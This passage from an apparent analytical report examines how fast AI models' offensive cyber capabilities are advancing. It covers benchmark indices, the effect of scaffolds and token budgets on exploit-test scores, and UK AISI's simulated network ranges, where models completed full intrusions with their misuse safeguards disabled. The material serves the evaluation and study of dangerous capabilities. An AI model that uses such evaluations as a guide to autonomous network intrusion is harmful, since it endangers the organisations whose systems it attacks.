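Epoch AI built the Cyber-ECI, a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. Like the time-horizon method, an index of this kind uses a logistic curve that compares a model's ability with a test's difficulty, but it estimates both from the scores instead of measuring difficulty by how long humans take. If most models do badly on one benchmark and well on another, the first must be harder. The index can also compare two models that never took the same test, through other models that share tests with each of them.

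The resulting score has no natural unit, so Epoch converts distances from its trend line into months. If the line rises by one point a month and a model scores seven points above it, the model is seven months ahead. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13) of a straight line through the leading scores since early 2025. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5).

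Neither interval includes zero. Models from two companies are ahead of the trend, so the result is less likely to be a fluke or a quirk of one company's tests. The Mythos Preview figure is for the version Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026. An earlier checkpoint scored close to GPT-5.5.

The index combines data of very uneven quality. Epoch took some scores from company reports and read others off published charts. It also rescaled some benchmarks to allow for impossible tasks, so that 65% on ExploitGym counts as a perfect score. Setting the maximum too low would make the best models look stronger than they are, but Epoch found that any maximum of 50% or higher gave similar results. Epoch also left out Mythos Preview's three complete attacks on Cooling Tower, an AISI range that no other model had finished, because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed. This omission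 would make Mythos Preview look weaker than it is.

The Cyber-ECI is also not fully independent of the time horizons, because it includes AISI's CTF scores and Lyptus's runs of two benchmarks. An error in those results would affect both kinds of trend. The index's independent evidence comes mainly from the newer exploit tests, which account for much of Mythos Preview's lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) states that posts in the series where the analysis appeared give their authors' views, not necessarily Epoch AI's.

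### Whether the pace changed

A steeper line through recent models is weak evidence of a change of pace if it is fitted to only a few models. Suppose six models come out three months apart, and their horizons double every 8 months, except that the last model is 7 months ahead of that trend. A line fitted to all six has a doubling time of 6 months, but without the last model the doubling time is 8 months. AISI checked for this problem by leaving out one model at a time, and its February estimate passed.

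A good fit over a long period also doesn't show that the pace stayed the same. Peters' single exponential had an R² of 0.94, where 1 means every point lies on the curve. But if horizons doubled every 10 months for four years and then every 5 months for two more, with a new model every six months, a single exponential through all the models would have a doubling time of 7.8 months and an R² of 0.97. When horizons grow from seconds to hours, almost any steadily rising curve fits well.

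*Think Fast* (2026) ran into this difficulty with a different kind of time horizon, for tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. An exponential curve had an R² of 0.87 and a hyperbola had 0.82. The fits were close, but the curves describe very different progress, because each doubling on a hyperbola takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity at a fixed date. The paper preferred the exponential partly because small changes in the data moved that date a great deal. It also found doubling times of 246 to 387 days for different subject areas, but called all of these estimates highly noisy because each relied on fewer benchmarks, which is also a problem for a trend fitted to cyber tasks alone.

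The fitted slope also depends on the start date. An analyst who picks the date after looking at the curve can make the recent slope steeper by starting just after a slow stretch. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits METR's horizons from both 2019 and 2023, and resamples the models 10,000 times to see how much the projections depend on which ones are included. The resampling does not account for uncertainty about the tasks.

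AISI had a better reason for starting in late 2024, because reasoning models were a new kind of system. Progress in AI as a whole also appears to have sped up at about that time. Epoch AI reports that the best scores on its general index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Cyber capability probably sped up too, but the cyber series include too few earlier models to show this well on their own.

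A further acceleration in late 2025 or early 2026 is harder to judge. Epoch estimates that Mythos Preview, in April 2026, reached the level the old trend predicted for November 2026. Progress could have continued at the old pace until Mythos Preview, which then jumped seven months ahead. Or the pace could have risen in November 2025, with models making a year's worth of progress in five months, 2.4 times the old rate. Both accounts fit Mythos Preview equally well, and GPT-5.5 came out too close to it to show which is right.

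The models released just before Mythos Preview are weak evidence for the second account. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, were already above both of Lyptus's trend lines. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off leap, they should have been near the old trend. But it is unclear how far above the lines they were, and two high points at the end of a series can be due to chance.

The best test of a trend is how well it predicts models that came out after it was fitted. *The Customer Is the Builder* proposes this check for METR's data. The later models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 effectively provided one for AISI's February estimate, and both beat its prediction by a wide margin. This is good evidence that 4.7 months was too slow a pace for those two models, but it doesn't show whether capability jumped or followed a steeper trend, because both would produce the same miss.

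### Models after the spring of 2026

Later models should settle the question, but the tests used for the existing trends are becoming too easy to measure them. Doroshenko lists scores of 100% for Opus 4.6 on InterCode-CTF and for GPT-5.3 Codex on the terminal-command test NL2Bash, both from Lyptus's runs. Perfect scores on short tasks have little effect on a time-horizon estimate if the longer tasks are still hard. Perfect scores on the longest tasks prevent an estimate, because the task length at which success drops to 80% or 50% is then longer than any the model attempted. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports a similar warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years were becoming saturated within months.

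A ceiling can hide a slowdown as well as an acceleration. METR's rule leaves out models that exceed the ceiling. This keeps unreliable numbers out of the fit, but it also removes the newest models, which are needed to tell whether the pace has changed.

The first evidence from after the spring suggested a smaller gain. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI describes it as modestly better. Two months of progress at the old pace would have kept the seven-month lead without extending it. At 2.4 times that pace, the model would have gained nearly five months' worth. "Modestly better" sounds closer to two months' worth, which would fit an isolated step, although one model from one company is weak evidence.

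GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, points the other way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a suite built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The odds of solving a challenge therefore rose about 3.5-fold between these two OpenAI models. Of the three suites Irregular used, FrontierCyber showed the largest improvement, so it gives the most favourable picture of Astra's progress.

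AISI had earlier been uncertain about a new trend, but by December it described a rapid advance since April 2026. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying there was "currently no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". AISI had just seen two Astra models solve a network that GPT-5.6 Sol had not taken over in any attempt.

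These results make it less likely that progress returned to the old line after Mythos Preview. A faster but constant growth rate and a growth rate that keeps rising could explain them equally well. To distinguish between the two, testers would need to run Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol, both Astra models and their successors on the same tasks with the same budget. FrontierCyber is still hard enough for this comparison, since GPT-6 Astra left 140 of its challenges unsolved.

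## The same model tested in different ways

A new model often arrives with a better scaffold, a larger token budget or more experienced testers, so a higher score can have several causes. Researchers can separate them by testing the same model in different ways. In some of these experiments, the score rose more than it often does from one model to the next.

### Project Naptime

In April 2024, Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a collection of security tests for language models. In some tests, a model received the source code of a small program with a memory flaw and had to find an input that would trigger the flaw. Every model did poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

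Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, argued that Meta's test setup made these tasks unrealistically hard. The model had to answer at once, in a fixed format, without writing out any reasoning. It also could not test a guess on the program and then correct it, as human researchers do.

Glazunov and Brand's alternative was Project Naptime, the forerunner of Google's Big Sleep system. It let a model browse the code, run small scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt, and it checked each proposed solution automatically. They ran the same four models both ways. These are the scores on the buffer-overflow tests, in which a program writes more data into memory than it has set aside room for (1.00 is a perfect score):

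| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Google announced a twentyfold improvement, from the 0.05 that Meta had reported for GPT-4 Turbo to 1.00. The first score came from one attempt and the second from many, but the single-attempt score of 0.71 is still a large gain for a model that nobody had retrained. Extra attempts alone could not have produced the improvement, since twenty attempts with Meta's prompt got GPT-4 Turbo to only 0.20, and all its successes there were partial solutions worth half a point.

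GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit, because it has to make several tool calls in a row and get each one right. Starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo with Meta's prompt, switching to GPT-4 Turbo adds 0.01 to the score and switching to Naptime adds 0.03, but doing both adds 0.70. Nearly all of the 0.70 required both changes, so there is no good way to say what share came from the model.

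A tester who had kept Meta's prompt would have seen both models perform equally badly. Poor elicitation can hide a jump as well as exaggerate one, and Glazunov and Brand warned that a breakthrough could go unnoticed for this reason.

The wording of the task also mattered. Neither prompt told the model to look for a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence that did, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Much of the smaller model's apparent lack of skill was a failure to understand the task.

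On a second group of tests, the gains were smaller and came from several sources. GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when Glazunov and Brand added software that detects memory errors more reliably, before they gave the model any tools. Naptime's tools raised the score only to 0.36, and allowing twenty attempts raised it to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the programs had an easy, unintended way to crash. With that removed, the twenty-attempt score fell to 0.55.

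The researchers drew only modest conclusions from these results, because every test program contained a flaw and the model always had the information needed to reach it. Much of the work of finding flaws in real software is deciding where to look.

### Plain agents on InterCode-CTF

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, did something similar with InterCode-CTF, the benchmark of high-school exercises. They work at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, and the benchmark's makers had reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of 100.

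The original scaffold limited a model to ten commands per task, showed it at most 500 characters of each command's output and let it look back at only its last five steps. In this setup, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 within ten attempts.

Turtayev and colleagues gave GPT-4o its full history, more of the output, up to 30 turns and a wider set of standard tools. They also had it write down a thought before each command and make a plan partway through. With these changes, GPT-4o solved 79 of the 85 tasks within five attempts. Their headline figure of 81 tasks, or 95%, came from having o1-preview write the plan instead.

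Extra attempts can't explain the rise from 43 to 79, because the better scaffold had fewer attempts. The odds of solving a task rose about thirteenfold after some weeks of work on the scaffold. On the steeper reading of the Cybench results, a year of new models raised the odds there by about as much, although the two benchmarks are too different to compare closely.

No single improvement was decisive. When the researchers removed the improvements one at a time, the model usually solved two to four fewer tasks. The largest drop, eight tasks, came from going back to the original way of reading the model's commands. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been caused by formatting.

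A weak setup can also make scores appear to jump. With the original scaffold and a single attempt per task, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 26 tasks and the September version of o1-preview solved 49. On a chart, performance would nearly double in about a month, after falling from the 40 tasks solved by a June 2023 version of GPT-4. But with better conditions and a few more attempts, GPT-4o could solve far more than 49 tasks, so the sudden rise would have been weak evidence of what the two models could do at their best.

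There are two reasons to discount the 95%. First, Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available, so their lead over an earlier study is smaller in tasks solved (81 against 72 out of 100) than in percentages. Second, they suspected contamination. When they told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, though seven of these may just have been easy. Contamination can't explain much of the before-and-after difference, because the training data was the same both times. Longer runs give a model more chances to recall a flag, but nine tasks are far fewer than the increase of 36, from 43 to 79.

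### Larger token budgets

By late 2025, models could work productively for much longer, so the token budget affected test results more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint experiment with Irregular on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Earlier models had tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly increased the cost. Newer models kept finding solutions as the budget grew. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after passing 10 million tokens.

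AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If newer models gain more per doubling, the gap between an old model and a new one depends on the budget the tester chooses. For example, if an old model scores 20% at 2.5 million tokens and gains 2 points per doubling, while a new one scores 25% and gains 5, they are 5 points apart at 2.5 million tokens and about 18 points apart at 50 million. Two testers could therefore accurately report modest progress at the smaller budget and a jump at the larger one.

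*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) suggests that some models gain less from extra time partly because they stop before reaching the limit. Open-weight models used their full 90 minutes on only 4.6% of its software-security tasks, compared with 23.3% for closed models.

More tokens are also a poor substitute for a good scaffold. In *AgentXploit* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can find and confirm attacks on other AI agents, OpenAI's Codex rose from 38.4% to 45.8% with four times the tokens. With the same cap as the paper's specialised scaffold, Codex reached 46.3%, while the specialised scaffold scored 59.3%. The larger budget therefore closed about 8 points of a 21-point gap.

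Lyptus Research's two horizons for GPT-5.3 Codex, which The Decoder gives as 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, make it possible to express the effect of a larger budget in months. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, the difference is worth:

- log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 1.76 doublings
- 1.76 × 5.7 ≈ 10 months of progress

Giving one model five times as many tokens raised its score as much as ten months of new releases had raised the best score. That gain is larger than Mythos Preview's estimated lead over the trend.

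The ten-month figure is probably too high. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned online summary of the study, states that Lyptus re-ran only the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If so, the model kept its earlier successes and got a second attempt at its failures, as well as a larger budget.

The formula for time horizons gives a rough estimate of how much a second attempt raises the measured horizon. Suppose the model had one attempt at each task at first and two later, and that its attempts are independent. If it solves a task with probability *p* on one attempt, it solves it at least once in two attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², which reaches 50% when *p* is about 29%. If the horizon is 3.1 hours and success falls gradually with task length (an *a* of 0.7), the model has a 29% chance on tasks of about 7.4 hours. The measured horizon would then rise from 3.1 to 7.4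 hours even if the extra tokens had no effect. With a steeper curve (an *a* of 2), it would rise to only 4.2 hours.

Real failures are less random than this. In US AISI's tests, o1 failed 22 of the 40 Cybench tasks on all ten attempts, and one more try at such a task would rarely succeed. The second chance probably accounts for some of Lyptus's gain, but how much is unclear. Re-running the same failures with the original two million tokens would have shown this. AISI's experiment avoids the problem because it counts successes as they accumulate within the same long attempts.

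*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) describes a test that repeated five failed runs with a limit of 600 tool calls. One succeeded, on call 317, after 12 rejected submissions in the first 300 calls. The new instructions also told the model to persist, and the scaffold automatically made it continue. All three changes were made together, so according to the paper, the success can't be credited to the call limit alone. The result does show that a recorded failure can be arbitrary, since a limit of 300 calls would have stopped the same run 17 calls before it succeeded.

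According to The Decoder, Lyptus's researchers took the jump to 10.5 hours as a sign that they were still underestimating the rate of progress. A low token budget makes any model look weaker, but it makes progress look slower only if newer models lose more from it than older ones, which UK AISI's results suggest they do. AISI acknowledges that the 2.5-million-token cap behind its trend line holds back recent models most, so its trend may be too flat. A tester who raised the budget partway through a series would instead overstate progress, by crediting the new models with gains that some older ones might also have shown with a larger budget.

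### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

A laboratory can also change a model while keeping its name. Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview from the version that Anthropic gave on 7 April 2026 to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Some of the published benchmark results came from the early checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Sceptics who saw little difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were therefore partly right about the early checkpoint, but not about the version the partners received.

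UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on two simulated networks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The first checkpoint finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and did not finish Cooling Tower in any. A newer checkpoint, tested later, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

Each checkpoint made only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the newer one's lead could be luck. If the two were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded overall, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result and Epoch's index, which draws on far more tasks, make luck a less likely explanation. On that index, the early checkpoint was about 3 months ahead of trend, close to GPT-5.5, and the April version was about 7 months ahead. The difference between these two versions of one model equals roughly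 four months of progress at the earlier pace, but both estimates have wide intervals, so it could be much smaller or larger.

The first checkpoint also scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on AISI's exercises, if a second-hand account is correct. The personal blog monkfrom.earth reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% (±8.0 points) on AISI's expert-level exercises and Mythos Preview scored 68.6% (±8.7).

UK AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new release. A release can also make gradual progress look like a jump, because laboratories train models for months and outsiders usually can't test them until they are shared. If a model improved by one point a week for 26 weeks, its developers would see steady progress, while everyone else would see no change for half a year and then a 26-point rise on the day of release. If the laboratory waited twice as long between releases, the rise would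 be twice as large, even though the model improved at the same rate.

Measuring distance from a trend line corrects for long gaps between releases, so "7 months ahead" is more informative than the raw rise in score. It doesn't correct for differences in how quickly laboratories share a finished model with testers. If most models reached testers three months after training ended and one reached them immediately, it would look three months ahead even if it were no better than the others for the date its training ended.

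Two checkpoints can't show that ability grew smoothly during training. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports that exam scores rose sharply partway through training, and the ability to write exploits might too. Anthropic could check by running the same test on many checkpoints. Until a laboratory publishes such results, a jump at release could follow either a gradual or a sudden rise during training.

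### Models compared under one setup

Most of the elicitation errors described so far made early models look weaker than they were, so later gains look larger. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, lists the single attempt per task as a limitation of his first study. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model, could not complete any of the multi-stage attack scenarios in the test. The model showed knowledge of the individual techniques but was unreliable at putting them in order and adapting when something failed. Irregular cautioned that finding the model's upper limit might require other scaffolds. When a model completes no scenarios, any later success looks sudden, even if a better scaffold could have produced one earlier.

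But models still differ widely when testers hold the setup constant. Anthropic gave six of its models 18 patched vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and asked them to use each patch to build a working demonstration of the flaw. Every model had three trials per vulnerability and three million tokens per trial. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 of the 18, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview produced 13 of its demonstrations within 40 minutes, about half the time Opus 4.8 needed for 11. The number of trials and the token budget can't explain these gaps, though the scaffold might explain a little if Anthropic built it with its newer models in mind.

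XBOW, a security company, tested Mythos Preview independently. The Decoder reports that the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. It also reports that XBOW found the model's precision unprecedented "token-for-token", so the company didn't attribute the improvement to a larger token budget. In XBOW's comparison, Mythos Preview found about 11 vulnerabilities for each one it missed, compared with about 7.5 for GPT-5.5 and between 2 and 5 for earlier models.

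Smaller gaps can easily be noise, even under a fixed setup. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 17% to 12% on a single attempt, but Opus 4.7 led by 15% to 11% when scores were averaged over three attempts. GPT-5.5 scored 32% by either measure, and 44% if a task counted as solved when any of the three attempts succeeded. Its lead is too large to depend on the choice of measure. But GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's own scaffold and the other models ran in different ones, so the lead can't be attributed to the model alone.

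These comparisons suggest that elicitation can easily distort the size of a single step but explains much less of the rise over several years. If the larger budget was worth close to ten months for GPT-5.3 Codex, an unnoticed change in test conditions could create or hide a lead like Mythos Preview's. This probably didn't happen in UK AISI's results, because the institute tested Mythos Preview with the same small budget and simple scaffold as earlier models, and it still scored far above the trend. UK AISI probably understated the step, since the small budget limits recent models most.

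Over a longer period, the model matters more than the token budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that using ten times the tokens raised performance on The Last Ones by up to 59%. It also found that, at a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose nearly sixfold, from 1.7 to 9.8 steps, across models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o, the oldest of these models, stopped making progress long before using its 10 million tokens. A larger budget would therefore not have taken it further, though a scaffold from 2026 might have.

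## Attacks on simulated networks

GPT-4o stopped early in The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI built because capture-the-flag challenges had become too narrow a test. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute moved from adapting public exercises to designing its own ranges, because the public exercises were unrealistic, not very complex, and barely represented the monitoring a real intruder faces.

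### How the first two ranges work

AISI's first two ranges are The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. NIST, the American standards agency, writes that experts arrange the weaknesses in this kind of range into a chain, so a way through always exists. The model starts with access to the network and must find and complete the remaining steps alone.

The Last Ones simulates a corporate network. It has 32 steps across four subnets (separate parts of the network) and about 20 machines, according to TechInformed. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment, and has seven steps.

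The steps are checkpoints, so testers can report how far an attempt got as well as whether it finished. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes an AISI chart that marks nine milestones in The Last Ones, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. The chart's lines for the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens.

Neither range has active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alerts. In a real company, an intruder who sets off an alert at step 5 may never reach step 6. When Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

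### Average steps and complete attacks

With 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones over ten attempts and never finished it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April. In July, NIST reported that the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

By a rough comparison, the best average rose about three times as fast after February 2026 as before. It rose by about 14 steps in the 18 months from August 2024 to February 2026, and by 12.5 in the next five months. The starting point is GPT-4o, from August 2024, which averaged 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens. It stalled so early that this score can be compared with the later results at 100 million.

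Reading that as a change of pace assumes that every step is equally hard. If one difficult step holds up every model for a year, and the steps after it are easy, the average will jump once models can get past the difficult one.

Other models soon finished the range too. GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten attempts, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in one of ten. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, while GLM-5.2, which NIST calls the most capable open-weight model of June 2026, averaged 11. Kimi K3 finished the attack within about four months of the first model to do so, and Moonshot later released its weights, which lets other people run the model on their own machines.

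### Testing the arithmetic of long chains

Small gains in reliability at each step can turn repeated failure into success on an attack with many steps. The results on The Last Ones can be used to check whether this happened.

If a model completes each step with probability *p* and stops at the first step it fails, the average number of steps it completes is:

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

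Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a *p* of about 0.953. At that level of reliability, it should have finished about two of its ten attempts (21%), but it finished none. This alone is weak evidence against the formula, because ten failures would still happen about 9% of the time.

The formula also predicts how far unsuccessful attempts get. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or about 220 steps in total. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of them, so the other seven averaged about 18. The formula predicts only 13, because it assumes an attempt is equally likely to fail at each step it reaches.

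| Model | Average steps | Implied *p* | Complete runs in ten: predicted | Complete runs in ten: actual | Steps in failed runs: predicted | Steps in failed runs: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0.953 | 2.1 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 0.958 | 2.5 | 1 | 12 | 15 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 0.976 | 4.6 | 3 | 13 | 18 |

All three models finished less often than the formula predicts, but their failed attempts got further than predicted. Together they finished four of thirty attempts, while the formula predicts about nine. If the formula were right, the chance of four or fewer finishes would be about 2%.

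A chain with one very hard step in the middle fits the results much better than uniform reliability does. Suppose a model always completes the first 17 steps, gets past step 18 with probability *h*, and then always completes the rest. It completes 17 + 15*h* steps on average. If *h* is zero, it averages 17 steps and never finishes. If *h* is 0.3, it averages 21.5 steps and finishes three times in ten, almost exactly like Mythos Preview. This layout is made up, and real attempts fail at other steps too.

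About 70% of the rise from 16 steps to 22 came from Mythos Preview's three complete attempts. In the other seven, it averaged only about two steps more than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's advantage was mostly that it could sometimes get past whatever stopped Opus 4.6.

The ability to get past a hard step may have grown gradually. If Opus 4.6 had a 10% chance of getting past it on each attempt, it would still have failed all ten attempts about a third of the time. Ten attempts per model are too few to tell whether the success rate rose to 30% from 10% or from zero.

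This analysis has two problems. TechInformed describes the path as largely sequential, so a model may sometimes be able to skip a step or take it out of order. More importantly, a model can try a step many times, and a run can end because it reaches its token limit. Mythos Preview was still making progress near its limit of 100 million tokens, so some of its failed runs may have run out of tokens partway along the chain. That would also produce few early failures and few complete runs.

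Cooling Tower is better evidence that a single obstacle can block a model. Mythos Preview's first checkpoint never finished it, even though its results on The Last Ones imply that it would complete seven steps of that kind 84% of the time. AISI reports that the model got stuck on the ordinary computer systems in the range, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The result also shows that step counts from different ranges aren't comparable, because each range's designers decide how much work counts as one step.

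The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did finish Cooling Tower, so by May 2026 a model had completed both of AISI's original ranges.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI worked on it for five months with SpecterOps, an American security company. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route, so nobody knew in advance that a complete attack was possible. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, second-hand, that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

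The company keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that detects attacks on individual machines. The models started with access to the network but no login details. They had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems, which would give them control of those systems.

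AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models. These are the results, with times and costs as Help Net Security gives them:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget.

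GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of achieving them. But all twelve runs were on the same network, Zero Energy, so they show that the model could break into that network reliably and are much weaker evidence of how many other networks it could break into.

Both Astra models had a pass rate of 100%, but GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released a little over two months after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, took about a third of the time at about 40% of the cost. The models were still improving after the pass rate had reached its maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes from which to calculate a median time, and the results don't show whether it came very close to the goal or made almost no progress.

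AISI reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The difference may be partly due to the new test, since a model has less need for original research when a network's designers have planted a way through it. Results from the earlier ranges therefore don't show when models first became capable of this behaviour.

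### What the Zero Energy result covers

The most serious caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models start closer to the goal than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise", although the models still had no login details.

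Because of the head start, the result doesn't show whether the models could have broken in from outside. The head start matters less for a comparison with The Last Ones, where the attack also begins after the intruder has gained access. AISI didn't design the test to include a misconfigured router, although real companies misconfigure routers too. The institute plans to fix the error and test models starting both outside and inside the network.

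AISI also disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

Automatic protection ran on the network's machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to alerts. A team would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra and nearly two days to notice one by GPT-6 Astra. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time.

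Some technical protections were missing too. AISI turned off a group of Windows security features because they didn't work well in the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, protects stored login details, which could matter in a test about obtaining an administrator's password. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up recently published flaws.

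The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old systems. It is hard to say whether this made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network. A larger network takes longer to explore, but old systems and careless users give an intruder more ways in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

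Haigh warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or can evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. These judgements are compatible, since many companies are less well protected than Zero Energy.

Most of the caveats concern how hard the range was, and they explain much less of the difference between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even though AISI disabled the safeguards of all three models and it presumably faced the same router, missing updates and absence of defenders as the other two.

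The choice of models is a bigger problem for dating the advance. AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. The Astra models may well be far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, as Infosecurity Magazine writes, but these results can't show it without a test of Mythos Preview on the same network. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI plans to test other companies' models. Until it does, we know only that one company's models went from failure to success between July and September 2026. An Anthropic model might have succeeded earlier.

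### GPT-6 Astra on other tests

Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three test suites. Atomic Challenges tests single skills. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. FrontierCyber uses real systems, including phones, databases and live networks, with many of their usual defences in place and no planted flaws.

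FrontierCyber challenges have no planted flaw, so nobody knows how hard one is before a model solves it. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that Irregular predicts the difficulty from factors such as the programming language, how thoroughly other people have already searched the system, and the number of steps an attack would need. Irregular also plants markers that reveal partial progress. For example, a phone may contain an app with a unique name, which the web browser should not be able to see. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions.

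| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single skills: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single skills: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: elite | 0% | 0% |

Scores for single skills rose modestly, while success on whole scenarios in CyScenarioBench more than doubled. Both can be true because small gains on each step compound over a long attack. A model that completes each step 94% of the time finishes a 21-step attack 27% of the time, while one that completes each step about 97.5% of the time finishes it 59% of the time. The 21 steps are a hypothetical number chosen to fit the scores, and Irregular's single tasks are not the steps of its scenarios. Still, an improvement too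 small to notice on the single tasks could produce the whole rise on CyScenarioBench.

The single-skill scores may also understate the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% on network attack, so no later model could have gained more than six points.

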